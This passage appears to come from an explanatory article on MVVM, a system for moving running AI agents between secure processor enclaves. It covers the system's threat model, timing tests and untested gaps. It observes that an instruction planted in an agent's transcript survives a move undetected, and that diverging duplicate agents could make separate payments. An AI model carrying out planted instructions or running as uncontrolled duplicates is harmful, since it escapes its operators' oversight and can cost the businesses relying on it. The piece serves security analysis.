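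In MVVM's threat model, the attacker may control the operating system, the network and everything else outside the enclave, and the agent itself may be malicious. Yang, Zheng and colleagues assume that the chip makers' security features work as specified and that MVVM's own software, about 15,000 lines of C++, has no exploitable errors.

They tested 18 workloads on a MacBook Pro and two Intel servers, one of which had Nvidia H100 graphics processors. For a workspace of 4 GB, the times were:

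| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Save the state | 2.1 seconds |
| Send it, compressed to about 900 MB, at 1 gigabit per second | 7.2 seconds |
| Restore it | 1.8 seconds |
| Total | About 11 seconds |

Attestation took about 50 milliseconds, and encryption slowed programs by less than 3%. Copies of memory taken during moves contained only encrypted data, and altered code failed attestation. The researchers report that no data was exposed in more than 1,000 moves.

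These results support the claim that a running agent can move quickly and privately between different processors. The evidence for protection on every platform is weaker, because the tests included no AMD server, phone or RISC-V microcontroller, all of which the design is meant to cover. MVVM can also use graphics processors that lack encrypted memory, where a prompt has to be readable while the model processes it.

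Yang, Zheng and colleagues did not test whether an agent behaves the same way after a move. MVVM runs a few standard inputs through the model on the new processor and compares the outputs with expected values, within a tolerance. This check could reveal a wrong or damaged model, but not an instruction planted in the transcript, which MVVM is designed to reproduce exactly.

They did not test for harmful duplicates either, and part of the design makes duplicates more likely. To survive network failures, MVVM keeps several copies of an agent, some with smaller models, and lets them differ until the connection returns. When the researchers cut the network, a local copy took over within 200 milliseconds. This is useful for a writing assistant, but with the invoice agent, two copies could make payments with separate counters, one running on a model the company never tested.

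Later work on moving enclaves has taken up some of these problems. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) treats checking that a program has run correctly before its state moves as a fundamental challenge. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a protocol for small devices that prevents two copies of an enclave from running at once. The new enclave restores the state but can't process input until the old one is gone. If a message gets lost at the wrong moment, the two still never run together, but the device owner may presumably be left with neither. A company that used this protocol for its invoice agent would therefore need a separate record of the day's payments to restart from.
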